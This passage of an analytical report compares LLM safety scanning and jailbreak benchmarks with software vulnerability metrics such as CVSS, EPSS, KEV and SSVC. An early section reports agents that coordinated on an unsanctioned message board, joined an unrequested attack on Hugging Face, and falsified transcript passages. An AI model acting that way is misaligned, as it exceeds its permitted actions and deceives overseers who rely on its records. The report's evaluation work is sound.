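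The results don't show which explanation is right. Refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak protects against styles the developer knows, but not against others, and it may block harmless requests too. A tester could put harmless requests through the same transformations. If a system refuses those as well, it is probably reacting to the style. Maple and colleagues say they may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future work.

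### Failures that single prompts don't reach

Each test in the MLCommons benchmark evaluates one answer to one text message, so the benchmark leaves out longer conversations, images and systems that use tools. Some models fail far more often in longer conversations than on single prompts, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Cisco's tests. Some scanners run multi-turn attacks, but messages written in advance can't adapt to the model's answers.

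A model that can send email or run code may cause harm through its actions even when its written answer looks harmless. Detecting this requires a record of the actions and their results. Maple and colleagues cite WASP, a test of web agents that distinguishes between attacks that divert an agent from its task and attacks that achieve the attacker's whole goal. A scanner that counted every diversion as a success would overstate the number of completed attacks.

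Most harmful-request probes also test only for harm that someone asks for. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which each agent was supposed to work alone on assigned software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked for that attack, so a list of forbidden requests would not have revealed the risk. The agents had also falsified small passages in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, so a detector that read only the transcripts would have had some false evidence.

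A scan of the model alone can also make a product look more dangerous than it is, because the scan leaves out the product's filters, message limits, account suspensions and human approval of payments. A scan of the finished product includes the filters, but it can still miss account suspensions if the company has exempted the tester's account.

### Old probes as regression tests

Despite these gaps, a fixed probe set is useful for checking whether a new version of a model has become worse. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of language models, describes a test that used 11,167 Promptfoo cases, fixed in advance so that every model would get the same ones. The test excluded jailbreaks that adapt to the target, because their prompts depend on the target's responses.

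This defense of fixed sets works better when results get worse than when they improve. If a new version fails on many prompts that the old one passed, something has probably become worse, and training on the test prompts is an unlikely cause. If the new version does better, it may be safer or may just have learned the prompts.

An unchanged score is ambiguous too, because the set may have become too easy to show a decline. On the new prompts from Deniz and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters had a safety score of 93.8%, while the 27-billion version scored 85.5%. On the older tests, the gap was only 1.1 points. These models differ in size and are not successive releases, and the selection of new prompts favored ones on which models disagree, which tends to widen gaps. Still, a three-point threshold like the one Conley and Chang propose would have flagged the drop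 only on the new prompts.

Amazon tests with both old and new prompts. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes internal test sets that the company kept updating with results from evaluations and red teaming, while checking that models didn't get worse on risks it had already found. Scores from an updated set can't be compared directly with earlier scores, but a tester can restore the comparison by also running the new prompts on the old version of the model, if it is still available.

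## Whether flaw counts and severity scores predict attacks on software

Adding prompts to a scanner can raise the number of findings even when the model stays the same. Public counts of software flaws have a similar weakness, but researchers can compare those counts with records of attacks.

### What a count of flaws measures

In August 2008, a single researcher caused a jump in reports of symlink vulnerabilities, which let an attacker plant a shortcut file that makes a program overwrite another file. Reports rose because the researcher had a crude but effective way of searching for this one kind of flaw, not because software had become worse.

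Christey and Martin both maintained large vulnerability databases, and they were tired of seeing people use the totals to decide which of two products was safer. Their *Buying Into the Bias* (2013) explains that the totals are affected by what researchers choose to examine and publish. For example, one prominent researcher of industrial control systems stopped publishing flaws and kept them as a competitive advantage for a new business. That lowers the public count for those systems without making them any safer.

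The databases also distort the counts and scores. The same ten flaws may get one identifier in one database and ten in another, which Christey and Martin call abstraction bias. No database includes every report, partly because many are in languages that its staff can't read easily. When a report is vague, the staff often score the flaw as if it had the worst possible impact.

A company that scans its own network relies on its scanner rather than on these totals. Network scanners miss some flaws and report others that don't exist. Their results are more detailed and accurate when they can log in to a machine than when they can only probe it from outside.

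*A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation* (Holm and Rodhe, 2020) tested how many scanner findings an attacker could use. A scan of 1,179 virtual machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency reported 719,132 vulnerabilities. Holm and Rodhe then looked for matching attacks in Metasploit, a popular collection of ready-made exploits, and ran those that would give an attacker access or extra privileges. Of 5,839 attempts, 185 (3.2%) succeeded.

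A skilled attacker would probably have done better than the experimenters. One of the exploits has 52 settings, and they changed only the ones they needed to run each attack. An exploit with a low success rate can also still do harm. EternalBlue, which spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world in 2017, worked in 33 of 236 attempts.

### Counts compared with attacks

In *Some Vulnerabilities Are Different Than Others* (2014), Nayak, Marino and colleagues compared flaw counts with attacks on users' computers. They took the flaws from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalog, which adds details and severity scores to CVEs. They counted a flaw as exploited if the antivirus maker Symantec had a signature for recognizing attacks on it.

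| Product | Disclosed flaws | Exploited flaws | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 860 | 132 | 15.3% |
| Internet Explorer | 759 | 108 | 14.2% |
| Adobe Reader | 337 | 44 | 13.1% |
| Microsoft Office | 163 | 50 | 30.7% |

The number of disclosed flaws is of some use here. Windows ranks first and Internet Explorer second by both disclosed and exploited flaws, and only Reader and Office change places. But Internet Explorer 5 had nearly three times as many disclosed flaws as Office 2000, although attackers had exploited 27 in each.

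The counts were much worse at predicting how often users faced an attack. Nayak and colleagues used Symantec's reports from 6.3 million computers over four years, and counted an attack only if the computer had the vulnerable product installed. Internet Explorer 8 and Reader 9 each had 29 exploited flaws, but about 0.04% of the computers with Internet Explorer 8 recorded an attack on one of those flaws, compared with 24.2% of those with Reader 9. Reader 10 had 13 exploited flaws, and 0.02% of the computers with it recorded an attack on one. Adobe had added a protected mode to that version, which probably explains much of the drop.

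These reports cover only Symantec's customers, who may be more careful than other people. They also record attacks that the software blocked, so they measure attempted attacks rather than successful ones.

Companies often want one number for the security of a whole system, just as garak's users want one for a model. Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*, tested 18 ways of calculating such a number from the CVSS data on a system's flaws. They used logs from an international cyber defense exercise with more than 100 participants to measure how long each of 34 successful attacks took. If the numbers measured security well, attackers should have needed longer to break into systems with better scores.

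None of the 18 metrics correlated strongly with the time taken. Metrics that used more of the data did better than those based only on the most severe flaw, which is some evidence against grading a system by its worst result, as garak does for groups of probes. The evidence is limited because the sample is small and includes no failed attacks.

### How a severity score is built

The older studies used CVSS version 2, in which an assessor scores a flaw by answering six questions. Three cover how hard the flaw is to exploit, based on whether the attacker can work over a network, how complicated the attack is, and how many times the attacker has to log in. The other three cover how much the attacker could read data (confidentiality), change it (integrity), or stop the system from working (availability), with each rated as complete, partial or none.

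Each answer has a fixed numerical value. The first three values give an exploitability score and the other three an impact score, both on a scale up to 10. If the flaw has any impact, the base score is

(0.6 × impact + 0.4 × exploitability − 1.5) × 1.176

rounded to one decimal place. Suppose an attacker can easily exploit a flaw over the network without logging in. If the damage is complete in all three respects, impact and exploitability are both 10, and so is the base score. If the damage is only partial in all three, impact falls to 6.4 and the base score to 7.5.

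The formula has no term for how many people use the software, whether anyone has written an exploit, or what an attacker would gain. The "exploitability" score describes only the technical obstacles to an attack, not how likely an attack is. Almost all flaws score between 8 and 10 on it, and a two-point difference in that range changes the base score by less than one point.

Scorers answer more questions in version 4.0, including whether a user has to do something for the attack to work and whether the damage spreads to other systems. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the possible answers. FIRST, the nonprofit that maintains CVSS, also replaced the formula. It sorted the possible combinations of answers into 270 sets and had experts compare their severity, according to its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023). Software now looks up the score in a table based on those comparisons. The scores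 therefore still express expert opinion about severity, and FIRST didn't fit them to records of attacks.

CVSS can include some of the missing information through threat metrics, which cover whether attackers are using a flaw, and environmental metrics, which cover how much the affected system matters to its owner. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification, the default values for both assume the worst. Unless someone changes them, a flaw that nobody has attacked gets the same score as one in heavy use. NVD doesn't assess either group, so the scores most people look up are worst-case.

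### Allodi and Massacci's case-control study

Even if CVSS doesn't measure the probability of attack, attackers might still prefer severe flaws. Allodi and Massacci (2013) tested this in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* with a case-control study, the method that linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. Those studies compared people who had lung cancer with similar people who didn't, and looked back at who had smoked. In Allodi and Massacci's study, exploitation in the wild corresponds to the cancer and a high CVSS score corresponds to smoking.

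They combined four data sources:

- NVD provided scores for 49,599 flaws.
- Exploit-DB, a public archive, listed 8,122 flaws with published exploit code. Researchers often write such code to demonstrate that a flaw is real.
- EKITS, a list they compiled themselves, contained 114 flaws used in more than 90 exploit kits. Criminals buy these kits on the black market and use them to infect people who visit a website.
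- Symantec's public records showed which 1,277 flaws had appeared in real attacks, but not how often.

Before any matching, severe flaws were more likely to have been attacked, according to Symantec's records. The records showed attacks on about 9% of the NVD flaws scoring 9 or higher, compared with 2% of those between 6 and 9 and 1% of those below 6. Most of the highest-scoring flaws therefore had no recorded attack, and 21% of the flaws that did have one scored below 6.

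This simple comparison can mislead. NVD includes old and rare programs, and Symantec might not detect attacks on them however severe their flaws are. Allodi and Massacci therefore drew random samples from NVD, Exploit-DB and EKITS that resembled the exploited flaws. In the main analysis, they matched on the three damage ratings. If half of the exploited flaws allowed complete damage, for example, about half of the sample would too. They then checked which flaws in the sample were in Symantec's records, and repeated the whole procedure 400 times. These are the median results for the NVD samples:

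| CVSS score | Exploited | No recorded exploitation | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or higher | 48 | 912 | 5.0% |
| Below 6 | 4 | 285 | 1.4% |

Suppose a company treats a score of 6 or higher as a warning that attackers will exploit the flaw. The warning would catch 48 of the 52 exploited flaws, a sensitivity of 92%, but would leave alone only 285 of the 1,197 unexploited flaws, a specificity of 24%. If the company fixed every flaw that the warning flagged, it would fix 19 flaws with no recorded attack for each exploited one.

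Allodi and Massacci define risk reduction as the difference between the two shares in the last column. Their median for NVD was 3.5 percentage points. The differences were larger for flaws with published exploit code and for flaws in exploit kits:

| Source of the sample | Exploited, score 6 or higher | Exploited, score below 6 | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD | 48 of 960 (5.0%) | 4 of 289 (1.4%) | 3.5 points |
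| Exploit-DB | 104 of 878 (11.8%) | 3 of 235 (1.3%) | 10.5 points |
| Exploit kits | 76 of 93 (81.7%) | 2 of 10 (20.0%) | 61.7 points |

The last row is less certain than it looks, because only ten flaws in the kits had low scores. All 400 repetitions sampled the same ten flaws and gave the same result, so the published confidence interval has no width. Two out of ten is compatible with a true share between about 3% and 56%. There is stronger evidence that flaws in exploit kits were attacked, since about three quarters of them appeared in Symantec's records. Published exploit code was a much weaker sign of attack, and only 393 of Symantec's 1,277 flaws were in Exploit-DB.

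Allodi and Massacci conclude that fixing flaws just because they have a high CVSS score reduces risk negligibly. Their comparison with seat belts, which makes belts look more than ten times as effective as CVSS, mixes two measures. The 43% for seat belts is a proportional fall in deaths, whereas their own figure is a difference in percentage points, which can't be large when attackers exploit so few flaws. Calculated proportionally, the fall from 5.0% to 1.4% is 72%. A low CVSS score is therefore somewhat reassuring, even though a high one is a poor reason to expect an attack.

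The result for NVD also depends on the matching. When Allodi and Massacci added controls for the year and the affected software, the risk reduction ranged from about 8.5 points to minus 20 points. A negative figure means attackers were more likely to exploit the flaws with low scores. They warn that matching by software adds a lot of noise because a flaw in one component can affect several browsers.

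*Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014) is a later version of the study. In *Risk-based vulnerability management*, Allodi (2015) reports risk reductions of about 4% for CVSS alone, 40% with published exploit code and up to 80% with black-market exploits. The reduction for CVSS alone was never statistically distinguishable from the reduction from picking flaws at random.

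### Why attackers ignore most severe flaws

Allodi argues that attackers weigh effort against reward. The 2013 data fit this argument. Flaws of medium complexity that allow severe damage made up 32.5% of the exploited flaws but only 7.7% of those in NVD. Attackers apparently accept extra work if the reward is large enough, while they exploit easy flaws whether the damage is minor or severe.

CVSS combines a flaw's impact and attack complexity into one score, which hides how they interact. In *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity*, Allodi and Massacci (2017) combined them differently to estimate how many attacks a flaw would attract. Their measure did at least as well as current practice with about half the patching. The components of a severity score can therefore be useful even when the total score predicts attacks poorly.

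Attackers also have little reason to use every flaw that would work, since one is often enough. In *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018), Allodi cites work showing that attackers may use an exploit for two or three years before replacing it on a large scale. The article describes an analysis of about 20 zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers used before the public knew of them. Attackers used two of them in millions of attacks, and most of the others in a few dozen.

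Nayak and colleagues found a similar concentration in attacks on Windows. The ten most attacked flaws all had severity scores of 9.3 or higher, but the number of attacks ranged from 17.9 million for the flaw behind the Conficker worm to 93 for the tenth. The second most attacked flaw had the same score as the Conficker flaw, 10, but accounted for only about 56,000 attacks.

### The defense of CVSS

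The simplest defense of CVSS is that it was never meant to forecast attacks. FIRST warns in its user guide against using base scores alone to assess risk, and its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes them as a common baseline that organizations should adjust to their own situation. FIRST also maintains a separate score, EPSS, that estimates the probability of exploitation.

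This defends the scoring system well, but not the rules that rely on it. Companies that accept credit cards must have no flaws with a base score above 4 in their systems. US government guidance has told organizations to use base scores to help decide which flaws to fix first. Allodi and Massacci's results count against policies like these, whatever FIRST intended.

Severity also matters because risk depends on both the probability of an attack and the damage it would do. Allodi and Massacci limit their advice to ordinary users and companies that aren't worth a targeted attack. They say any demonstrated exploit is a problem for a nuclear power plant, where even a software crash could cause a national emergency.

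Severity has some connection with attacks. OODA Loop's *Only 5.5% of all vulnerabilities are ever exploited in the wild* (2019) reports on a study of 76,000 flaws found between 2009 and 2018. Attackers had exploited 4,183 of them, and they exploited severe flaws more often than others. The 5.5% share is lower than the 15% that Nayak and colleagues found, probably because Nayak's team studied only four very popular targets.

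The attack records are also incomplete. Symantec's data mostly miss targeted attacks on particular companies, so some flaws counted as false alarms may have been exploited. Suppose Symantec had recorded only half of the exploited flaws, regardless of their scores. Then in the NVD sample, 10% of the flagged flaws and 2.8% of the others would have been exploited, and the risk reduction would be about 7 points instead of 3.5. About nine in ten warnings would still be false alarms.

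Even with better records, CVSS could look like a bad predictor partly because people act on its scores. If companies fix severe flaws first, fewer machines remain vulnerable to them, and attackers may turn to other flaws. None of these studies measures how large this effect is.

### Disagreement between assessors

A severity score can also depend on who assigns it. Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, asked 73 people to rate 30 flaws with CVSS version 3. The raters were 35 students without security training, 19 students with it, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched that of FIRST's expert group.

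People with security training or experience were more accurate overall, but the professionals had no clear advantage over the security students. The researchers found that ratings could vary a great deal and noted that even experts often disagree. But none of the participants had rated flaws with version 3 before, so people who do it every day are probably more consistent.

Changing one answer can move a flaw into a different severity category, even when the software is the same. In the version 2 example with a score of 7.5, changing the damage to confidentiality from partial to complete raises the score to 9.0, which moves the flaw from Allodi and Massacci's medium category to their high one.

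### What carries over to language models

Christey and Martin's criticisms apply almost unchanged to scanner findings. A tester who adds a hundred encoded prompts to a scan can make the count jump, as the symlink researcher did. One jailbreak worded four ways can count as one finding or four.

These percentages don't apply to language models. Calculating that attackers exploit 5.5% of known software flaws requires a list of those flaws, which CVE provides. Language models have no comparable list, because anyone can write another prompt and the same prompt may fail once and succeed the next time. Testers could group prompts by technique and calculate the share of techniques that people use maliciously, but the result would depend on how they defined the groups.

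Turning a finding into an attack can also take more work for software than for a model. A vulnerability report may describe a flaw without including a working exploit, and exploits can be expensive. The creator of the Blackhole exploit kit advertised a budget of $100,000 for buying zero-day exploits (Dumitraș, 2014). A jailbreak finding already contains a prompt that worked at least once, and anyone who sees it can copy it. This is a reason to expect people to use a larger share of published jailbreaks than of published software flaws.

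Turning a successful attack into harm may be harder with a model than with other software. An exploit that gives an attacker control of a computer has already done serious damage, while a jailbroken chatbot usually produces only text. Someone still has to use that text, and it may be wrong or available elsewhere. The difference is smaller for models that can run code or send email.

Models are also repaired differently from other software. A software patch can close a particular flaw for everyone who installs it, but many people don't, which helps explain why old exploits remain useful. A company that hosts a model can change it for all users at once. But training the model to refuse one prompt may not stop a reworded version, and the company can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

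Allodi and Massacci's method could in principle work for models. Researchers would collect prompts from known cases of misuse, match them with similar prompts from a scanner, and check whether the scanner had rated the misused prompts as more serious. They would need an equivalent of Symantec's records, which would have to come largely from the companies that run the models.

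## How exploit prediction ranks software flaws

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. Its developers train it on records of attacks, the kind of evidence Allodi and Massacci used to test CVSS. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest description of EPSS, covering version 3.

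### From attack records to a daily probability

The attack records come from four organizations with sensors around the world. Some sensors monitor traffic on company networks, and others are honeypots, decoy computers set up to attract attackers. For each CVE and each day, the developers note whether any sensor detected an attempt to exploit the flaw. An attempt counts even if it failed or the targeted machine didn't have the flaw. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors recorded attempts against 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of the 192,035 published by then.

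Version 3 of the model uses 1,477 variables that might explain why attackers chose some flaws and ignored others. Of these, 1,096 identify the software's vendor, 188 identify the type of weakness, and 147 record phrases in the flaw's description, such as "remote attacker". The rest include the flaw's age, whether exploit code is public, and how often people have mentioned the flaw on Twitter. The model receives the individual CVSS ratings instead of the total score, so it can learn which combinations of damage and difficulty attract attackers.

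Training starts with a decision tree, which sorts flaws by a series of conditions, such as whether Metasploit contains an exploit for them. The next tree corrects some of the first tree's errors, and the process continues for 65 rounds. Together the trees give each flaw a probability.

EPSS recalculates the probabilities every day, because exploit code may appear or a flaw may start to attract attention. For example, CVE-2025-68613 scored 3.5% a week after its publication in December 2025 and had reached 63.8% by day 30. By March, the US government had confirmed that attackers were exploiting it.

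The scores have the same gaps as the sensor data they are based on. A sensor detects an attack only if someone has written a signature for it. Most sensors sit where a company's network meets the internet, so they are less likely to detect attacks on medical devices or industrial equipment, or attacks by someone who already has access to a machine. They also can't distinguish criminals from researchers, although Jacobs and colleagues think researchers cause only a small share of the activity.

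### Coverage and efficiency

Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a ranking selects, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that are exploited. Suppose a company's software has 1,000 flaws, attackers exploit 50 of them, and the company fixes 100. If attackers exploit 30 of those 100, coverage is 60% and efficiency is 30%. Fixing everything would raise coverage to 100% but lower efficiency to 5%.

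Jacobs and colleagues trained version 3 on data through October 2022, scored all published CVEs on December 1, and checked which ones attackers tried to exploit in the next 30 days. The table compares several rules for choosing which flaws to fix.

| Rule | Share of CVEs selected | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 9.1 or higher | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS version 2 | about 15% | 69.9% | 18.5% |
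| EPSS version 3 | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| EPSS version 3 of 36% or higher | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| Exploit available in Metasploit | about 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |

Attackers tried to exploit roughly 4% of all CVEs that month, so a company choosing at random would have had an efficiency of about 4%. The CVSS rule did only a little better. To reach 82% coverage with CVSS, a company would have had to fix every flaw scoring 7 or higher, about 110,000 flaws. With EPSS, it could have reached the same coverage by fixing just under 14,000.

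This test was probably easier than predicting attacks on new flaws. It separated the training and test data by date, so a flaw that attackers were already using during the training year could appear again in the test. The same sensors supplied the training records and the correct answers, so the model's score would not drop if it failed to predict a type of attack that the sensors could not detect.

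A probability should also be right on average, so that attackers exploit about 30% of the flaws that score near 30%. The predicted and observed shares in this test matched closely. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. Jacobs and colleagues call this very low, but Brier scores tend to be low when events are rare. A forecaster who gave every flaw a 4% probability would have scored about 0.04.

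### From version 1 to version 5

The first version, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2019, had only 16 variables and fit in a spreadsheet. It estimated the probability that a flaw would be exploited in the first year after its publication. FIRST formed a working group in 2020, and daily scores began in January 2021, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. Members of the group said a one-year forecast was of little use for deciding what to fix next, so version 2 switched to 30 days in March 2022. It also replaced the spreadsheet with a machine-learning model that had more than 1,000 variables. Version 3 followed in 2023, and version 4 on March 17, 2025, when the sensors were recording attacks on around 12,000 flaws every month, as Jacobs (2025) reports in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*.

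EPSS version 5 came out on June 15, 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* says the new version covers more than 318,000 CVEs, is better at recognizing published exploit code, and produces more accurate probabilities. Empirical Security generates the scores that FIRST publishes, and it also sells faster updates. On data from May 4, 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 on the company's measure of ranking quality and version 5 scored 0.633, a 23% improvement. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one about 0.025.

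The measure appears to be the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly a ranking's average efficiency across all levels of coverage. Version 3 scored 0.78 in the 2022 test. Version 4's lower score could reflect a change in the data rather than a worse model. A random ranking's score equals the share of flaws that attackers exploit, and this share had apparently fallen from about 4% to 2.5%, which makes a high score harder to reach. Only the comparison between versions 4 and 5 uses the same data for both.

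A new version of the model can also change a flaw's score when the threat hasn't changed. The score of CVE-2026-5613 rose from 0.09% to 0.69% on the day of the switch to version 5, according to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613*. The new model probably caused the rise, though the tracker lists no cause. A company that sets an alarm for sudden rises has to know when the version changes, as does a garak user comparing two scans.

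### A record of exploited flaws

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog is the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set it up in 2021, along with a directive that gave federal agencies deadlines to fix the listed flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

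The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists flaws that attackers have already exploited, so researchers can use it to check rankings. 0dayNews' *Vulnerability Guides* counted 1,812 entries in the catalog, and 64% of them had a CVSS score below 9.0. A company that fixed only flaws scoring 9.0 or higher would have skipped almost two thirds of the catalog.

But KEV is far from complete. At the end of 2022, it listed 866 flaws, while the EPSS sensors had recorded attempts against 12,243. In the December 2022 test, fixing every flaw in KEV would have given an efficiency of 53.2% but a coverage of only 5.9%. The catalog also gives the date CISA listed a flaw, which may be long after the first attack.

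The sensors miss some attacks that KEV includes. *Day 9｜EPSS* (蔡小靚, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2025-21590, a flaw in Juniper network equipment that is in KEV but had an EPSS score of 1.7%. An attacker needs local access to exploit it, and it has appeared in only a few targeted attacks, which internet-facing sensors are unlikely to detect. A low EPSS score is therefore less reassuring for an organization that expects targeted attacks.

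### One flaw through a decision tree

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that returns an action instead of a score. Carnegie Mellon University created it in 2019 with CISA, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, and organizations can adapt the tree to their own priorities. CISA's newest tree comes from a directive of June 10, 2026, which replaced the 2021 directive. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists its four questions:

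- Is the flaw in KEV?
- Can untrusted people reach the affected machine over a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting the flaw?
- Does the flaw give an attacker partial or total control?

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that the agency publishes answers to all of these questions except the second, which depends on where an organization has installed the software.

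CVE-2015-3246 is a flaw in libuser, a Linux library for managing user accounts. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) describes it as useless to an attacker who isn't already on the machine. The flaw is in KEV. On a federal agency's internal server, it wouldn't be publicly exposed, and attackers presumably couldn't automate the whole attack because they would first have to break in some other way. The deadline would then be 14 days whether attackers gained partial or total control, so the answer to the fourth question wouldn't matter. This matches the two weeks that ComplianceHub.Wiki reports.

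If CISA had not listed the flaw, the agency could have waited until the server's next major upgrade. If the same flaw were on a publicly exposed server and gave total control, the agency would have three days to fix it and would have to check for a break-in. Taking that server off the internet would restore the 14-day deadline. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that the directive allows for such changes.

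The tree can set a short deadline without proof of exploitation. A flaw outside KEV also gets three days if the machine is exposed, attackers can automate the attack, and a successful attack gives them total control.

CISA's earlier tree gave more weight to what the affected system was for. Analysts had to consider whether an organization's essential work depended on the software and how badly people could be hurt (CISA, 2022). For example, if attackers were already using a flaw that gave them total control but that they couldn't automate, the result was "Track" (fix it with the usual updates) if the stakes were low, "Attend" (sooner than usual) if they were medium, and "Act" (as soon as possible) if they were high. The 2026 tree has no question about these stakes, presumably because agencies can answer four simple questions faster and more consistently. Neither tree uses EPSS.

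### A test against later KEV entries

Martinuz and Ceravolo (*Ties at the Top*, 2026) compared EPSS with CVSS on new flaws. For each CVE, they reconstructed both scores as of 30 days after its publication in the NVD, leaving out flaws already in KEV. They selected the top 5% by each score and counted how many of those flaws entered KEV during the next 180 days.

| Published | CVEs | Selected by each score | Later KEV entries | Selected by EPSS | Selected by CVSS | Selected by neither |
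|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 17 to December 31, 2025 | 38,368 | 1,919 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 15,141 | 758 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A random 5% of the 2025 flaws would have included two of the 40 later KEV entries on average. CVSS did somewhat better, and EPSS selected 16 of the 40. About one in 120 of the flaws EPSS selected entered KEV in that period, an efficiency of 0.83%. Its efficiency was 24.1% in the developers' test, and the gap is mainly because KEV listings are much rarer than exploitation attempts detected by sensors.

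The difference in 2025 is probably not due to chance. Two later entries were on both lists, 14 were only on the EPSS list, and three were only on the CVSS list. If the two rankings were equally good and the flaws were independent, a split at least as uneven as 14 to three would occur about 1.3% of the time. Martinuz and Ceravolo didn't calculate this probability because flaws may be related. In early 2026, the split was one to two, which is no evidence either way.

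Waiting 30 days gives EPSS time to incorporate new information, but attackers exploit some flaws sooner. In the 2025 group, 22 flaws entered KEV between the eighth and the thirtieth day after publication. When Martinuz and Ceravolo used scores from day 7 instead, EPSS selected 23 of 60 later entries and CVSS selected 14. EPSS and CVSS each selected ten of the 22 early entries.

The scores for both groups of flaws came from version 4 of EPSS, so the results don't show how well version 5 works. They also don't directly test what EPSS is meant to predict, attempted exploitation within 30 days. A flaw that attackers used but CISA didn't list counts here as a wrong selection.

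### Ties at 9.8

CVSS scores run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, so tens of thousands of flaws share only 101 possible scores. One of the most common high scores is 9.8. In CVSS version 3.1, this is the score of a flaw that anyone can easily exploit over a network, without logging in or tricking a user, and that severely damages confidentiality, integrity and availability.

In the 2025 group, the CVSS list had 1,919 places. 241 flaws scored above 9.8, leaving 1,678 places for the 3,743 flaws that scored exactly 9.8. CVSS does not rank flaws with the same score, so Martinuz and Ceravolo chose those published earliest. Publication date therefore determined 87% of the "CVSS" selections.

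Three of the 241 flaws scored above 9.8 later entered KEV, as did six of the 3,743 tied at 9.8. Depending on how ties were broken, the CVSS list could have included all six or none of them, for a total of three to nine of the 40 later entries, compared with 16 for EPSS.

The result for early 2026 is less stable, because CVSS's lead of one depends on the order in which NVD published tied flaws. Of the 169 flaws that scored above 9.8, one later entered KEV, as did four of the 1,434 that scored exactly 9.8. The 589 remaining places went to tied flaws published by February 11, which included three of those four. A different tie-breaking rule could have given CVSS anywhere from one to five later KEV entries. Random tie-breaking would have given it 2.6 on average, slightly fewer than EPSS's three.

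EPSS has far fewer ties because its probabilities have more decimal places. In the tests made 30 days after publication, at most 19 flaws tied at the cutoff, and which of them were included did not change the results at the 5% cutoff.

The CVSS results also depend on who assigned the scores. NVD supplied about a fifth of them in 2025 and a third in early 2026, while software vendors and other organizations supplied most of the rest. When Martinuz and Ceravolo ignored the scores from outside NVD, CVSS selected one of the 40 later entries in 2025 and none of the 11 in 2026. Most flaws then had no score and dropped to the bottom of the ranking, so these results don't show that NVD's scores are worse.

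### Low scores before an attack

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) judged EPSS much less favorably in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. They compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months. The Exploitability Index predicts exploitation from a flaw's description and from how often attackers have exploited the same product before. The four systems agreed only weakly, including on which flaws to rank highest. In a separate analysis of flaws in KEV, fewer than 20% had ever had an EPSS score above 50% before CISA listed them. CVSS tended to give such flaws high scores.

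Some disagreement among the systems is expected because only EPSS and the Exploitability Index are meant to predict exploitation. The weak agreement between those two is harder to justify. A company that uses several systems also has to decide in advance which one to follow when they conflict.

However, the 50% threshold is a poor test of a ranking. Suppose 100 flaws each have a 20% probability of exploitation, and attackers exploit 20 of them. The forecast was exactly right, even though no flaw scored above 50%. To rank flaws well, EPSS only has to score exploited flaws higher than the others. In the developers' 2022 test, a cutoff of 8.8% gave 82% coverage.

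According to Martinuz and Ceravolo, Koscinski and colleagues also checked EPSS scores only once a month, so they could have missed a rise shortly before a listing. Their result is still good evidence against waiting for a flaw's EPSS score to reach 50% before fixing it, since a company that did so would usually be too late.

High CVSS scores are common among unexploited flaws as well as exploited ones. Of the 3,984 flaws that scored 9.8 or higher in the 2025 group Martinuz and Ceravolo studied, nine later entered KEV.

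### A hundred small risks and two large ones

EPSS scores are probabilities, so they can be combined for a whole system, unlike CVSS scores. Suppose one server has 100 flaws with an EPSS score of 0.1% each, and another has two flaws with a score of 30% each. A count makes the first server look 50 times worse.

If the flaws are independent, the formula for repeated jailbreak attempts also gives the chance of at least one exploitation in the next 30 days:

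- First server: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%
- Second server: 1 − 0.7² = 51%

Flaws are often not independent, because attackers may use several flaws in the same product during one campaign or ignore the product altogether. If the 100 flaws were always exploited together, the chance for the first server would be only 0.1%. But the ranking holds even if the flaws aren't independent. The chance of at least one exploitation is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is 10% for the first server. It is also at least the largest of those probabilities, which is 30% for the second.

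Jacobs and colleagues suggest this kind of calculation for a laptop, a server or a whole company. An EPSS score is the probability that sensors somewhere in the world will detect an attempt to exploit the flaw, so the 51% is the chance that attackers will try to use at least one of the two flaws against someone. The chance that they will attack this particular server is usually much lower, and some attacks will fail.

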